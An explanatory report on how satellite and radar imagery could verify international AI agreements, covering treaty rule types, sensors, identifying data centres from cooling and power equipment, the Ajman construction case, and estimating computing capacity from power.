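# Satellite imagery and remote sensing for verifying agreements on AI

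## What satellites would be asked to check

Satellite verification of AI agreements is a proposal to use images from orbit to check whether states keep commitments that limit or regulate AI development, chips or data centres. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's forces from space. No AI agreement has used it yet. Current knowledge about it comes from civilian groups that track data centres for other reasons, research on verification, and the nuclear record.

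A state that accepts a limit on AI will want to know whether the others are keeping to it too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. Self-reporting does little to settle such suspicions. Satellites might do more, because they can pass over a country without its consent.

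Using satellites to verify AI agreements is plausible only because the leading AI systems are built and run in very large installations. Developers train a model (adjust its internal numbers using huge amounts of data) on thousands of specialised chips working together, then run the finished model for users on many more. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks these installations with satellite images and permits. Its *AI data centers* describes warehouses that draw as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. The biggest site in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the Amazon and Anthropic campus at New Carlisle, can supply its computing equipment with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Satellite images can show such a site's roofs, roads, grid connection and extensive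 cooling machinery, but not the chips and software inside.

In arms control, national technical means are a state's own satellites and other sensors, which it uses to monitor another state's compliance without that state's help. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), they comprised satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering in the agreements of the early 1970s. The negotiators never defined the term. Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, regard the vagueness as deliberate and add that everyone understood satellite imagery to be a major part. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, use the term more loosely for any method that needs no approval from the suspected state, including whistleblowers and customs records.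 The older, narrower sense is enough for satellite imagery.

### Five kinds of rule

An AI agreement could contain many different rules, and satellites would be of very uneven use in checking them.

The mildest requirement is registration, in which each party lists its data centres above some size, with their locations and perhaps their power supply. Analysts can compare the entries with satellite images and look for sites missing from the list.

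A limit on construction goes further by banning new data centres above a certain size, or extensions to old ones. Of the five kinds, this one suits satellites best, because building work covers a lot of ground and goes on for months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary daylight images are better for tracking construction than for tracking what a finished site does.

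The parties might instead cap computing capacity, at each site or across a whole country. The analyst then has to infer capacity from something else, usually power or cooling, and the inference has a margin of error. Satellites could check a high cap, such as 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, more easily than a low one. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s with their servers draw about 23 kilowatts, and a large office could house them without looking unusual from orbit.

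A fourth kind of rule bans or pauses certain training runs. Drafters usually state the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A run could reach the upper limit with far too little hardware for a satellite to notice. An H100 chip can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. A thousand of them running at half that rate would reach 10^24 in about twelve days, using roughly 1.5 MW. The Federation of American Scientists limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may sit in existing buildings and lack a distinctive appearance. Even at a known site, prohibited and permitted runs take place inside the same building, where satellites can't see them. Wasil and colleagues therefore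 treat unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres as separate violations, and satellites help mainly with detecting the data centres.

The last kind of rule limits chip production, so satellites would have to check fabs, the factories that make semiconductor chips on silicon wafers, rather than data centres. Wasil and colleagues include chip manufacturing among the things that remote sensing could detect, but they turn to on-site inspectors to determine how many chips a factory makes.

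### Declared and undeclared sites

Whatever rule an agreement sets, verifiers have to check declared sites, which are the facilities a party has reported. They also have to find undeclared sites, which the party should have reported but did not.

Checking a declared site is much the easier job. The analyst has the coordinates, orders an image, and compares it with the declaration. Suppose a party has declared a 100 MW data centre and the image shows enough cooling equipment for 300 MW. The discrepancy is a reason to ask questions, which the party can answer with documents or a site visit. If the analyst makes a mistake, the result is a wrong figure for a known site.

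Finding an undeclared site means searching a country for a building that may look like a warehouse. A mistake can leave the entire facility uncounted, and if a search finds nothing, the searchers may simply have missed it. A register helps somewhat, because searchers can set aside the large data centres on it and concentrate on the rest.

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from such searches. Wasil and colleagues are fairly hopeful, especially about infrared images, because computing equipment gives off heat that is difficult to mask, but their paper surveys methods and they did not try the search. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could pick out even very large data centres in daylight images without already knowing where to look. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips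 from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes a middle position, that satellite and aerial images could help to identify hidden data centres, especially where inspectors can visit the suspect sites.

These positions are closer than they sound, since satellites could find some hidden sites even if no treaty should depend on their finding all of them. The important empirical question is how large a site must be for satellites to find it reliably.

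### What the sensors record

Three types of satellite image are relevant. Optical imagery records reflected sunlight, both visible and near-infrared, and looks like a photograph taken from above. Thermal imagery records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, by day or night. In radar imagery, or synthetic aperture radar (SAR), the satellite sends out microwave pulses and builds a picture from the echoes. Radar works in darkness and through cloud, which blocks optical and thermal imagery.

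Resolution is the width of ground covered by one image pixel, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. The table shows how many pixels would cover the roof of an imaginary data hall 200 metres long and 100 metres wide.

| Images | Resolution | Pixels on the roof | At night | Through cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, optical, free | 10 m | 200 | No | No |
| Commercial optical | 50 cm | 80,000 | No | No |
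| Commercial optical | 30 cm | about 220,000 | No | No |
| Landsat, thermal, free | about 100 m | 2 | Yes | No |
| HotSat-2, thermal, commercial | 3.5 m | about 1,600 | Yes | No |
| Commercial radar | under 1 m | over 20,000 | Yes | Yes |

Two hundred pixels from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are enough to show that someone has cleared a field and put up a large building, but an analyst needs commercial images to tell what kind of building it is. The Federation of American Scientists sets 50 cm as the minimum resolution for seeing the main features of a data centre, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* recommends 30 cm or finer for counting the fans on each cooling unit.

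Until recently, the gap in thermal imagery was much wider. Comparing two Landsat pixels can show that an area is warmer than its surroundings, but each pixel is 100 metres across and mixes the roof with the car park and whatever is next door. HotSat-2, from the British company SatVu, went into commercial service on 29 June 2026. SatNews (2026) gives its resolution as 3.5 metres and reports that it can also record thermal video for up to 60 seconds. At that resolution, a row of cooling units may stand out from the roof beside it. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) claims that such images reveal whether a plant is working, and how hard, where optical and radar images cannot. However, SatVu sells these images, and its first ones showed two oil refineries and a gas plant, which give off heat at much higher temperatures than data centres do.

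Radar responds to the shape, roughness and material of surfaces, and metal structures return strong echoes. It passes through cloud, so it can reveal new buildings and equipment even when the sky stays overcast for weeks. Radar does not measure heat, and its images are harder to interpret than photographs. The civilian trackers have relied mostly on optical images.

A sharp image is of little use if it is old. Revisit time, the interval between two opportunities to image the same place, is about five days at the equator for a pair of Sentinel-2 satellites and about eight for the two current Landsat satellites together. If cloud spoils half the passes, a five-day revisit yields a clear optical image every ten days on average, and the wait can be far longer in a rainy season. The time of day matters too. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *Satellite* (2026), lists HotSat-2 in an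 orbit that crosses the equator at noon local time, and therefore around midnight on the other half of each circuit. One such satellite samples a site at much the same times of day on every visit. SatVu plans ten or more satellites within two to three years and, according to SatNews, up to 20 observations a day of high-value targets.

How often satellites need to take images depends on the rule. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so one clear image a month would catch a breach of a construction limit in good time. A pause on training would require far more frequent observation, because operators can start or stop a computing job in minutes. Even then, the images would give evidence only about whether the machines were busy.

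Cost also limits how much satellites can check. Analysts can buy an existing image from an archive or pay an operator to point a satellite at a chosen place, which is called tasking. Archive images are easier to get, but the buyer has to accept whatever dates exist. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent sharp image at anywhere from hundreds to several thousand dollars. A government could easily afford images of a hundred declared sites, but a single pass over all of China, about 9.6 million square kilometres, would cost some $144 million at the lowest of those prices. Cost limits civilian groups much sooner. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the entry for a large Chinese AI site in Inner Mongolia, draws on seven high-resolution images, and when Epoch AI updated it on 6 November the newest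 was eleven weeks old. Governments with their own reconnaissance satellites can presumably do better, but they do not publish how much better.

### Why power stands in for computing

None of these sensors can count chips, but an estimate is possible because of the power chips use and the heat they produce. A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. The operator needs bulky equipment both to supply the power and to remove the heat. According to Epoch AI, modern AI data centres produce so much heat that the cooling equipment extends outside the building, usually around it or on the roof.

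The computing equipment in a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can draw roughly 130 to 150 MW. Nvidia rates the server version of the chip at up to 700 watts, so the chips alone account for 70 MW. But each chip sits in a server that also contains ordinary processors, memory, networking and fans. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which brings the total for 100,000 chips to almost 130 MW. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for the rest of the computing equipment in the building, which raises it to about 145 MW.

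Colossus, the data centre that the AI company xAI built in Memphis, offers a rough check on this estimate. It has 200,000 AI chips and a published expected capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is 150 MW per 100,000 chips. The match is slightly less close than it looks, because the 300 MW has to cover cooling as well as computing.

People often confuse those two quantities, and analysts use separate terms for them. IT power is the electrical power that a data centre's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 100 MW of IT power would therefore need 120 to 140 MW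 in total. Ordinary PUE, the figure that companies prefer to publish, is based on energy used over a period and tends to be lower, because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days.

Both terms describe how much power a site can draw. Across the 99 data centres that Epoch AI covers, average use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of that capacity. A limit on actual computing would need to account for this difference, but a cap on capacity would not.

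The least reliable step is estimating a site's computing capacity from its power. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts each site's capacity into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of eight-bit operations by that of a single H100. It puts Horinger at about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or some 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists about 199,000 on 237 MW, or 840 per megawatt. The Nebraska site has three-quarters more computing capacity per megawatt because Google's chips are more efficient than the Huawei chips at Horinger. An analyst who knew the exact power of both sites but guessed the wrong chips would badly misjudge their computing capacity.

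Efficiency also improves with time. Epoch AI expects IT power at Omaha to grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, to 395 MW, and computing capacity to grow four and a half times, to 904,000 H100-equivalents. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing has doubled every seven. Satellites can help to estimate a site's power, but a cap set in megawatts would allow more and more computing unless negotiators lowered it as chips improved.

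## Recognising a data centre and following its construction

Large data centres and distribution warehouses both look mostly like flat, pale roofs from above, but they have different machinery outside. To identify a data centre, Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

The cooling equipment usually appears as rows of boxes with fans on top. Some are air-cooled chillers, which draw heat out of the data halls and blow it away through many small fans. Others are cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water and have a few very large fans. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and each fan spans eleven pixels in an image at 50 cm per pixel. Chiller fans are typically a little under a metre wide, so they span fewer than two pixels at that resolution and about three at 30 cm per pixel.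 Counting them therefore requires the sharper images.

Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the side of the building. They look like long, narrow boxes without fans, sometimes with exhaust stacks. Some sites also generate their main power with gas turbines, which are larger and have round stacks.

A substation takes power from the grid and lowers its voltage. In the United States it is normally an open grey slab covered with transformers, steel frames and cables. In China, operators often put a rectangular building over it, and the cables coming out may be the only sign of what is inside. Substations in the Gulf can be indoors too, probably to protect the equipment from the heat. An analyst trained on American sites could easily mistake an indoor substation for a small warehouse.

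Each of these features is common on its own. A cold store has cooling units, a hospital has generators and a steelworks has a substation. Bitcoin mines have rows of fans and a large grid connection, but they rarely have many generators, because their owners can let the machines stop. A building with all three features is probably a data centre, though a chip factory can also have them. If an analyst sees only lorries and loading bays around the edges, the building is more likely a warehouse.

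For each feature, the table gives the resolution an analyst needs, according to guidance from Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists, and a likely source of error.

| Feature | Resolution needed | What can mislead the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land or a large new building | 10 m | Warehouses and factories look the same |
| Cooling towers | 50 cm | Other cooling equipment with large fans |
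| Air-cooled chillers | 50 cm for the boxes, under 30 cm for the fans | Some data centres have no visible fans |
| Backup generators | 50 cm | Shipping containers have a similar shape |
| Open substation | 50 cm | It may serve a neighbouring site |
| Enclosed substation | 50 cm | It may look like any small building |

Even experienced analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and noticed the mistake only because the resulting power estimate was impossibly high for the building. Amazon's standard data centre is harder to recognise because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Generators may also become a weaker sign, because the largest AI sites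 increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak power.

Knowing which company is building a data centre helps a verifier recognise it, because companies reuse their designs and one confirmed site can serve as a template for others. After Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. A verifier would have fewer templates for a country that publishes little. The Federation drew most of its guidelines from American sites run by leading AI developers and warns that they are not strict rules.

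Once analysts can recognise the equipment, they can count it and compare the total with what the operator is allowed. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15. The company began removing turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The analysts knew the location and the limit, as they would at a declared site.

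### From cleared land to a working site

The machinery arrives late in construction. Until then an analyst has to rely on the building work, which follows a fairly regular order.

Builders clear the land first, so a verifier can see that a large project has started, roughly when, and on how much land. Clearing reveals almost nothing about the project's purpose, and the site's final size remains uncertain because the owner may clear more land later.

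The foundations then show the number and outline of the halls, and may also show how the interior will be laid out. Builders have to place column bases, internal walls and cable routes to suit the equipment that will stand above them, and a satellite can photograph that layout until the roof goes on. The Federation suggests that analysts could use such images to estimate the number of rows of racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), but it does not give a worked count. Even a correct count would leave a wide range of possible capacities, since a conventional rack may draw around 10 kilowatts and a dense AI rack more than 100.

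Steel framing comes next and indicates the building's height and how much of the planned hall is being built, though a warehouse frame can look much the same. Once the roof covers the frame, the floor plan can be seen only in archived images. Cladding, which encloses the walls, is hard to see from directly overhead, but a building with both a roof and cladding is ready for electronics.

An analyst can say with some confidence that a building is a data centre, and begin to estimate its power, only when the cooling and electrical equipment appears. Large sites often receive this equipment one hall at a time. The last stage is commissioning, in which engineers test the power and cooling systems before handing the building over. Little changes outside during commissioning, so an image can show that a site looks finished but not that it is running.

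A breach of a ban on new data centres begins when the land is cleared, but good evidence of what the building is for may come a year or more later. The Federation puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. For the very largest sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a total capacity of 1,000 MW. A verifier who waited for the chillers would lose much of that time, but asking about every large clearing would mean asking mostly about warehouses, factories and housing estates.

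Real projects also depart from the sequence. Work on the second phase of Fairwater stopped in January 2025. The October 2025 image of Colossus, which was already running, shows a yard of containers that suggests building or upgrading was still under way.

Software can help date construction. The American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called SMART to detect heavy construction automatically in series of satellite images. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (2024) describes one system built for it. The system takes the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image from each month, along with any sharper commercial images, and labels each with a construction phase. It dates the start of a project from the first image labelled as site preparation and the end from the last labelled as active construction.

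These phases are much coarser than the ones a human analyst uses, and they apply to any large building. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) hope to train a language model that can also identify what a building is for. In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, they turned the SMART labels for 21,837 Sentinel-2 images into questions and answers for training a model that takes both images and text. One of their sample outputs identifies a completed building as a probable data centre. So far they have presented the training data and the design, but no final results on accuracy.

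Nuclear monitoring offers a closer precedent. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) applies a statistical method to Natanz, the nuclear site where Iran has been building an underground centrifuge assembly plant. Sharp images of the work were infrequent, so the researchers used blurrier ones from Sentinel-2 to date and locate new construction between December 2019 and July 2024. They estimated the probability that each pixel contained a structure on each date, then looked for when the pattern changed. Verifiers of an AI agreement could do the same at a known site, using blurry images to date the construction and a few sharp ones to see the details.

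### The Ajman data centre

The Federation's study of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, compares a company's stated construction timeline with images of the ground. The company, Khazna, builds data centres and rents out the space. In mid-October 2024 it announced a 100 MW facility for AI, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center* (Alnaqbi, 2025) reproduces the announcement, in which Khazna said it had already broken ground, would finish in 15 months and would have the site operational by the third quarter of 2025.

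Those dates are a little odd even before checking them against satellite imagery. Fifteen months from the announcement is January 2026, so the two targets are consistent only if Khazna meant to open some halls before finishing the building, or was counting from an earlier start.

The claim to have broken ground was true, and construction may have started before the announcement. An image from 3 May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards with vehicles and materials. A Sentinel-2 image from 14 October shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. At 10 metres per pixel, a 100,000-square-metre facility covers about a thousand pixels, which is enough to confirm disturbed ground but not to identify the line. A sharper image from 16 November shows an unfinished road there.

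In a press release of 21 April 2025, reproduced in Mid-East.info's *Khazna Expands Infrastructure to Accelerate UAE’s Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Khazna said the "steel structures" at Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier, on 3 April, shows unfinished foundations and bare ground where the eastern part of the hall was to stand. The Federation concludes that the steel could not have been finished.

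That image is 18 days older than the press release, so it can't quite settle the matter alone. The later images make the case much stronger. In late May and June, a layer of what was probably concrete slabs was still spreading over a dark base layer. By 22 August, four months after the claim, thin metal supports stood on the foundations, but the foundation at the building's easternmost end was still exposed. If the supports are the steel structures, they were only nearing completion then.

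The Federation accepts that Khazna may have used the phrase to mean something other than the frame visible from above. Khazna could, for instance, have meant steel that a workshop had finished but nobody had yet put up. The images rule out a complete frame in April 2025, but they do not show that the company lied. An AI agreement could avoid this kind of dispute by defining its milestones as features visible from above, such as a roof over the whole building.

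The opening date also slipped. The April press release gave December 2026 for the "initial project phase", some 15 months after the original target for operation. A Sentinel-2 image from 13 November 2025, after the original target had passed, shows the roof well advanced. S&P Global (2025) still described the site as under construction and expected it to open in the second half of 2026. In February 2026 the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, approved Ajman's design documents. This is only the first step in certification and covers the plans, not the finished building (ITWeb, *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents*, 2026).

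Ajman was an easy case because the sky there is usually clear, the images were free, and Khazna had announced what it was building. Even so, the eight images in the study leave gaps of up to five months, and the Federation does not report any cooling units, generators or dedicated substation in them. The largest power installation nearby was a utility company's station, in a white-roofed building that was there before the data centre. For those eighteen months, the identification depended on Khazna's announcement, without which the images would have shown only a large industrial building of unknown purpose.

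Some company claims are easier to check. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), a Khazna executive describes progress at another site in the Emirates. He says that within about 12 months of the project's announcement the company had enclosed two 100 MW buildings, put equipment on their roofs and begun installation inside. A dated image could confirm or refute that the buildings were enclosed and had equipment on their roofs, but not that installation had begun inside.

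### Radar under cloud

In a cloudier country, an analyst would have to rely more on radar. To detect change, a radar satellite has to image the site from the same position and angle each time, so that differences between two images come from changes on the ground.

The simpler way to find such differences is to compare the strength of the echoes. A new metal frame usually makes a patch of the image brighter. But tall objects also cast radar shadows, so a patch may turn darker because something has been built next to it.

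The other way uses phase, which is the point in its cycle at which the returning wave reaches the satellite. Many high-resolution radar satellites use waves about 3 centimetres long, so a shift of a few millimetres on the ground can change the phase noticeably. Software scores how well the phases in two images match, on a scale from 0 to 1 called coherence. An undisturbed building stays near 1, while dug-up ground falls towards 0. This method can detect even vehicle tracks on soft ground, but it also picks up changes caused by growing plants and snow.

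In *Monitoring of Construction Activity by Change Detection on SAR Time Series*, Villamil Lopez and Stilla (2022) filter out vegetation by keeping only the strong, stable echoes that come from man-made objects. To filter out snow, they compare several images from before a given date with several from after it, and count a change only if every pair has low coherence. This excludes snow-covered roofs, which match their earlier images again after the thaw, but still detects demolished roofs, which never do.

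The researchers tested the software on 49 images of Munich taken over almost three years by the German radar satellite TerraSAR-X. It found new and renovated buildings and dated the end of the work. The images also showed scaffolding on one side of a university building during a period for which the researchers could find no optical image. The software missed a façade that faced away from the satellite, and it could not tell new buildings from renovations. The researchers suggest that counting strong echoes could distinguish them, since the number rises sharply when a new building goes up and hardly changes after a renovation.

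These results are promising but come without an error rate. Villamil Lopez and Stilla knew of no public set of confirmed changes to test against, so they checked the results mostly by eye. They also expect their method to work badly with free images from the European Sentinel-1 radar satellites, because those images are too coarse.

Sentinel-1 can still track large structures in simpler surroundings. *Global Offshore Wind Infrastructure* (2026) uses its images to trace the building and operation of wind farms at 15,606 locations between 2016 and early 2025. The start of construction remained difficult to detect. It would probably be even harder to detect for a data centre, which is built among roads and other buildings rather than in open water.

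Nobody has yet published a comparable test on data centres, and the Federation lists radar among the subjects for future research. Judging by the tests so far, an analyst who spotted a new building with radar would still need a clear optical image to tell what kind of building it is.

### What the outside cannot show

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite imagery is of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is difficult to determine from images the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation, which reports their argument, replies that images are still valuable for following construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Their objection is strongest against a limit on the number of chips, because an operator can install all the cooling equipment months before the chips arrive, and the empty hall will look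 like a full one from outside.

Images do not show who owns the chips either. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a site, or how much of it, because AI companies rent computing from cloud companies under agreements that are often secret. Knowing that Khazna is the builder at Ajman would not identify the chips' owner, since Khazna's business is renting space to others. This could matter a good deal if an AI agreement counted chips by owner and one country's companies rented halls in another.

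An analyst also cannot be sure that the work inside is AI, because data centres for ordinary cloud services have chillers, generators and substations too. AI chips use more power in a given space, so unusually heavy cooling for the size of the building is a hint, but the same halls can serve either purpose. In an April 2025 press release, Khazna advertised Ajman and two other new sites as suitable for both AI and cloud work.

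## Estimating power and computing capacity from images

Analysts can estimate a data center's electrical power by counting the cooling machines visible in an image, because cooling equipment of a given type and size can remove only so much heat. Epoch AI bases many of its estimates on this method. Images provide most of the information needed to estimate power. To estimate computing capacity from power, analysts also need to know the type of chip, which no image shows.

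### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, because Epoch AI uses one model for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers. A tower evaporates water, so each of its fans can carry away far more heat than a fan that only moves dry air. The analyst then counts the units on the site and the fans on each unit. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the images show rows of chillers with 24 fans apiece. The analyst also measures the diameter of the fans and the floor space of the whole unit on the image, because both help determine how much heat the unit can remove.

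These measurements go into a regression, which is a formula fitted to known examples. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that the visible features of a unit predict its cooling capacity (the rate at which it can remove heat) quite well. The regression gives a figure in megawatts for each unit, and the rest is arithmetic:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

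Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment has to remove along with the heat from the chips. It is larger than 1 but smaller than the peak PUE, because total facility power also includes the electricity that runs the cooling. Epoch AI uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4 unless it has better evidence. Air cooling, for example, tends to need a higher value than evaporative cooling.

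One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The regression gives about 30 MW per tower, or 210.5 MW for the building. Google's cooling overhead should be between 1 and its peak PUE of 1.2, which puts the IT power between 175 and 210 MW. An overhead of 1.1 would mean 191 MW of IT power and 230 MW for the whole facility.

For this building, a permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute count as one cooling tower ton, which equals 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts. The permit figure therefore comes to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, less than 1 per cent above the estimate from the image.

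That is very close for a calculation based on fourteen circles in a photograph. But the permit gives the flow of water rather than the heat removed, and the convention for converting one to the other assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius) in the tower. If it cooled by 7 degrees Celsius, the same flow would remove a quarter more heat. The comparison therefore confirms the nominal size of the equipment, but the heat it can remove in practice may differ.

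The match also depends on measuring the fans accurately. At 50 cm per pixel, an analyst could easily be one pixel out and record a 5.5-metre fan as 5 or 6 metres across. If cooling capacity is proportional to fan area, that error alone would change the estimate by nearly a fifth.

### From megawatts to chips

Once the analyst has an IT power, a third formula gives the number of chips:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

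Chip power is the maximum draw of a single chip, which manufacturers publish. The server overhead covers the power drawn by the rest of the server, and the IT overhead is the 14 per cent Epoch AI adds for other computing equipment in the building. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI works out the server overhead from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia system containing 72 B200 chips. Its chip counts for Google and Huawei therefore assume that their servers have roughly the same overheads as this Nvidia system.

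Two more steps turn the number of chips into computing capacity:

Performance = chip quantity × operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the H100's peak rate of eight-bit operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that rate because it assumes sparsity, which means skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI halves the listed figure because, to the best of its knowledge, most of the largest training runs do not use sparsity. An analyst who forgot to halve another chip's rate when it also assumed sparsity would double that chip's apparent capacity.

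The next table shows these formulas applied to 100 MW of IT power, once for the H100 and once for the newer B200 in an NVL72 system. The chip powers and operation rates come from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Step | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power of one chip | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Server overhead × IT overhead | 2.08 | 1.74 |
| Power per chip with overheads | 1.45 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Number of chips | 69,000 | 48,000 |
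| Peak eight-bit operations per second per chip | 2 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 |
| H100-equivalents | 69,000 | 121,000 |

The site with B200s has 30 per cent fewer chips but about 75 per cent more computing capacity. Its cooling equipment could be the same.

Real sites show similar differences. Epoch AI lists Abilene at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 MW, or about 1,240 per megawatt, which is close to the B200 column. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has the most IT power of any site on the list but ranks third in computing capacity, with 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 9 per cent less power than New Carlisle but 36 per cent more computing capacity.

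Huawei's chips widen the range further. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Huawei's large AI system uses 2.5 times as much power as the GB200 NVL72 for the same rate of 16-bit arithmetic. If the ratio is similar for eight-bit arithmetic, 100 MW of IT power would support only about 48,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei equipment. The same 100 MW could therefore support anywhere from 48,000 to 121,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which chips are installed, and images don't show that.

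ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100-equivalents for lack of a better unit, but warns that memory and software also affect how useful a chip is. For example, SemiAnalysis finds that the Huawei system needs only 1.2 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same amount of memory. For work that depends mainly on memory capacity, Huawei's disadvantage would therefore be much smaller than H100-equivalents suggest, although poor software could increase it.

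Analysts can estimate which chips a data centre uses from its owner and opening date. Epoch AI estimates which chips each company has bought and assumes that they go into service about three months after the sale. For a Google data centre operating in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chip, the TPU. For a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes B200s. Satellite images show roughly when a site opened, but the owner's name usually has to come from another source.

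Sometimes a company reveals how many chips it has installed. The analyst can then calculate IT power from the number of chips, instead of the reverse, and Epoch AI trusts the result more than an estimate from cooling equipment. But the company's figure can be ambiguous. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, quotes Elon Musk's claim that 110,000 "GB200 GPUs" were operating at Colossus 2. A GB200 is a unit that contains two B200 chips. In Epoch AI's experience, such figures usually count the individual chips, which would need about 230 MW of IT power. If Musk was counting GB200 units, the site would need 460 MW. Because the two readings differ by a factor of two, an image of the cooling equipment could help settle which he meant.

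### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site it estimates at 100 MW, that leaves a one in five chance that the true figure is below about 71 MW or above 140 MW.

The model has done better than that on the sites where Epoch AI could check it. For two sites, Epoch AI obtained the actual cooling capacity, and the model's estimates nearly matched it. For others, it had a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value.

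However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on this reference data, and the largest error was bigger before the tuning. A formula adjusted to fit a handful of sites usually fits new sites less well. Some of the reference values are also estimates themselves. The factor of 1.4 is therefore safer to use for new sites.

The manufacturers' specifications allow for even larger errors. A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Jacobs attributes this to fan speed, which analysts cannot determine from an image, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Epoch AI has not seen errors as large as a factor of two in practice. According to Jacobs, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, told reporters that cooling is a reliable proxy for power demand. The checks so far support his claim, but few have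 been done.

Uncertainty about the chip adds to the uncertainty about power. Suppose an analyst estimates a site at 100 MW and knows only that it uses either H100s or B200s. Its capacity could be anywhere from 49,000 H100-equivalents (71 MW of H100s) to 170,000 (140 MW of B200s), about three and a half times as many. Knowing the owner and the opening date would normally rule out most of that range, so it can help more than a sharper image in estimating computing capacity.

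When analysts add up many sites, overestimates at some partly offset underestimates at others. The total for all the sites in Epoch AI's list, roughly 15,000 MW of IT power, therefore probably has a smaller percentage error than the estimate for any one site. Errors that the sites share do not cancel. If operators generally install more cooling than they need, for example, the model will overestimate power at nearly every site, and adding more sites will not reduce the percentage error.

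### Wrong equipment and missing fans

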